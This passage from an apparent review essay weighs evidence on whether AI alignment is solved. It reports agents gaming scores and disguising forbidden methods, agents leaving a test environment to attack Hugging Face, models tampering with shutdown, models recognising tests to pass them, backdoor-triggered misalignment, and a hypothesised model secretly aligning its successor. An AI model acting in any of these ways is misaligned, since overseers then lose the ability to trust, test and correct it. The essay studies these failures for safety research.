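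*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about an earlier model, argues that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes goes beyond its evidence. The author worries that the model may have known when it was being tested, and that the AI judges grading it were very similar to it. The author does not conclude that the model was unsafe.

### Leike's case for optimism

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that alignment nevertheless "increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous early in 2025, when companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Some researchers had long predicted that this would produce deceptive agents with goals of their own, and the early results fitted the prediction. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied,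 and most models of that period would blackmail people in simulated scenarios to avoid being replaced. Leike wrote his colleagues a worried memo, which he now says "didn't age well".

Leike's main evidence is the automated audit. One AI invents a situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A second AI judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period.

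The fixes were also simple. Anthropic added some training examples and rewards to discourage blackmail and similar behaviour, and the rate in its tests fell almost to zero. Leike considers whether the models had merely learned to recognise the tests. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the final model was less aware of it and less misaligned. He concludes that test awareness played a fairly small part in the improvement, though he can't say the same for other companies' models.

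This is evidence against the view that ordinary training nearly always produces a badly misaligned system, and it suggests the extra work MIRI expected may be small for models like these. It is weaker evidence about behaviour outside the tests. Anthropic's models broke into the three organisations after Leike's figure for misbehaviour in one class of tests had fallen to nearly zero.

Leike says that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. He says that aligning systems whose actions people can't understand is an unsolved problem. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress.

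### AI that trains other AI

Leike thinks people only need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. This AI could then work on aligning its successors, so people wouldn't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a modest version of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026).

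Researchers gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models, including deception, power-seeking and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could not have a stronger model demonstrate good behaviour, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

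The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 88% afterwards, the method scored 80%, because honesty rose by 48 of a possible 60 percentage points. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method that scored 80% on one test and zero on another had a combined score of zero.

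The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a task. They closed 82% for deception but only 41% for power-seeking, the fault closest to the usual account of an AI catastrophe. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could learn from each attempt and because the best of about 150 noisy scores will usually be somewhat too high. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150, so the agents' ideas would be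 cheap even if people had to refine them.

A smaller experiment came closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the experiment measured only the same ten faults.

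A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but some agents disguised forbidden methods to get them past the reviewer. None of this affected the reported results. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued high scores harder might tamper with the scoring itself.

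The experiment works because a benchmark measures whether a method succeeded. Much of alignment research has no such benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents doing research would make systematic, unnoticed errors on tasks people find hard to judge. Training pushes the agents towards work that reviewers approve, so the remaining mistakes would be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Copies of one model would also tend to share their mistakes, whereas human research groups make different mistakes and can correct each other. Even correct results might then lead to an overconfident conclusion that a system was safe.

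Practical experience gives this worry some support. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which agents produced hundreds of batches of dense, jargon-filled work. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed mistaken impressions, and the agents sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score.

### Agents that left their test environment

During a test of their cybersecurity skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

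This resembles instrumental convergence, since pursuing a good score was enough to lead the agents to break into a company, without any wish for power or hatred of people. The incident also bears on Agar's expectation that people will notice and correct misbehaving agents while the agents are still clumsy. People did notice the attack, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. But according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

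Two months later OpenAI shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Pessimists can point out that one of the world's best-funded AI companies had built another model that exceeded its limits, though optimists can reply that the tests caught the problem before release.

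These cases show that some systems built by current methods exceed the limits their makers set, but not that all designs are unsafe.

Strictly, these incidents don't even refute the claim that all capable designs are safe, because none of the systems caused a catastrophe. Someone could believe that AI will occasionally break into companies but never do anything much worse. It would be odd to be confident of this after agents ignored the boundaries of a test to improve their scores, but the incidents are only evidence against it and don't disprove it.

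### Bad habits that spread

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows that a small change in training can affect seemingly unrelated behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

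The broader misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared. Its other misbehaviour also appeared mostly when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have thought the model well behaved.

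Thorstad expects models to learn general features of good conduct and apply them in new situations. Betley and colleagues found that models can generalise bad conduct just as readily. This can happen without anyone choosing bad examples. Evan Hubinger (2025) reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that models which learned to cheat during realistic training then became badly misaligned in other ways.

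Researchers have found remedies for both problems. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. Hubinger, who, like Leike, works at Anthropic, mentions "inoculation prompting", which means telling a model during training that the cheating is acceptable in that setting, so that it doesn't come to see itself as a cheat. These remedies suggest that such problems are easy to fix once somebody has found them.

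### Models that kept the machine running

The theorems about shutdown concern idealised agents, but Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research tested thirteen real language models in a study published in 2026. They gave each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that its computer was about to shut down, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. The model could allow the shutdown or tamper with the program that carried it out.

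In more than 100,000 trials, several leading models sometimes tampered with a mechanism for shutting them down. In one condition, a model did so 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The results varied greatly between models and depended on the wording and position of the instruction. The models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers normally use to set a model's rules.

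In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment. They suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering altogether.

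Their finding is a good reason to doubt that the model valued its own survival. It is less reassuring about shutdown in general, because an agent whose only goal is to finish its task also has a reason to keep running, and some of these models acted to keep running when their instructions left room for it. A clear instruction works for a model that aims to follow instructions, but neither experiment tested the harder case of a model whose goal conflicts with its instructions.

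### How much a good test result should count

Suppose that a safe system has a 95% chance of passing a company's safety tests, and that a misaligned one has a 60% chance because it often recognises a test and behaves itself. Someone who gives a new system a 0.5 chance of being safe should, after it passes, raise this to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.61.

If the system fails, the chance that it is safe falls to 0.11, so failure would be much more informative. How informative either result is depends mainly on how often a misaligned system would pass:

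| Chance that a misaligned system passes | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of safety after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If a system passed ten tests with independent results, the probability that it is safe would rise from 0.5 to 0.99. But if a misaligned system that recognises one test would recognise them all, the other nine results add almost no evidence that the system is safe.

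Nobody knows the figure for current models. Leike's evidence suggests that a misaligned model of late 2025 would often have failed. Hubinger agrees that the misalignment found so far has been easy to detect, since the models wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning and took invented scenarios to be real. But he notes that models are getting better at recognising tests, which would move them up the table.

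He hopes that researchers can bring them back down by looking inside the models. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned, but there is no obvious reason it should also be better at not thinking about the pretence. If a method of reading those thoughts cut a misaligned system's chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.1, a pass would justify 90% confidence that the system is safe, instead of 61%.

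### From today's models to more capable ones

Hubinger and Leike disagree less about current models than their conclusions suggest. Hubinger thinks most of them are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and an average human would reach after long reflection, he would probably pick Claude's. He worries that the problems expected to make alignment hard have not yet arisen.

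He lists three ways in which training could produce a misaligned system. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem:

- Learning to predict text could by itself create a misaligned agent (5–10%). This hasn't happened even in much larger models, and he has reduced his estimate to 1–5%.
- Reinforcement learning could bring out a misaligned character that the model picked up from its training text (10–15%). This has happened, but only in forms that people could easily spot. He expects more capable models to be able to play subtler and more dangerous characters.
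- Heavy training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, could create an agent with lasting goals of its own (20–25%). Such tasks reward gathering money and influence, and an agent with its own goals would have reason to scheme.

He worries most about the last, and wrote in November 2025 that companies had not yet done enough training of this kind to find out. Good results from models without this training are therefore weak evidence about future models that have it.

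A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* replies that each aligned model can help to align the next, only slightly more intelligent one, so people don't have to get from today's models to superintelligence in one jump. The commenter thinks the chain can start from a model that is already well aligned and, like Agar, expects people to learn from failures along the way.

Hubinger considers this the main hope and thinks it has a reasonable chance of working. But if people used a misaligned model to help design its successor, it could secretly align the successor with itself. It would not need to be able to take over the world, because it could leave any takeover to a later model. He also thinks the gap in intelligence between one model and the next is growing, which would make each step harder than the last. Another commenter, who had worked on an index that combines many capability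 tests, disputes this because models improve by about the same amount each year on that index.

The disagreement about gaps matters a great deal to the plan. If each step has a 98% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives ten steps is about 82%. If the steps get harder and the chance of success falls by one percentage point each time, from 98% to 89%, the chance of surviving all ten is about 51%. These figures are invented, but they show how someone could be impressed by every model so far and still be undecided about the tenth one from now.

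*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to offset the greater harm they could do. If a new model is half as likely to misbehave badly but could do four times as much damage, the expected damage doubles. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that capabilities are improving faster than alignment, and that the lack of a big disaster is only modest evidence against a rising risk.

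According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment is "very elastic to how much people try". He estimates that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce it to 7%.
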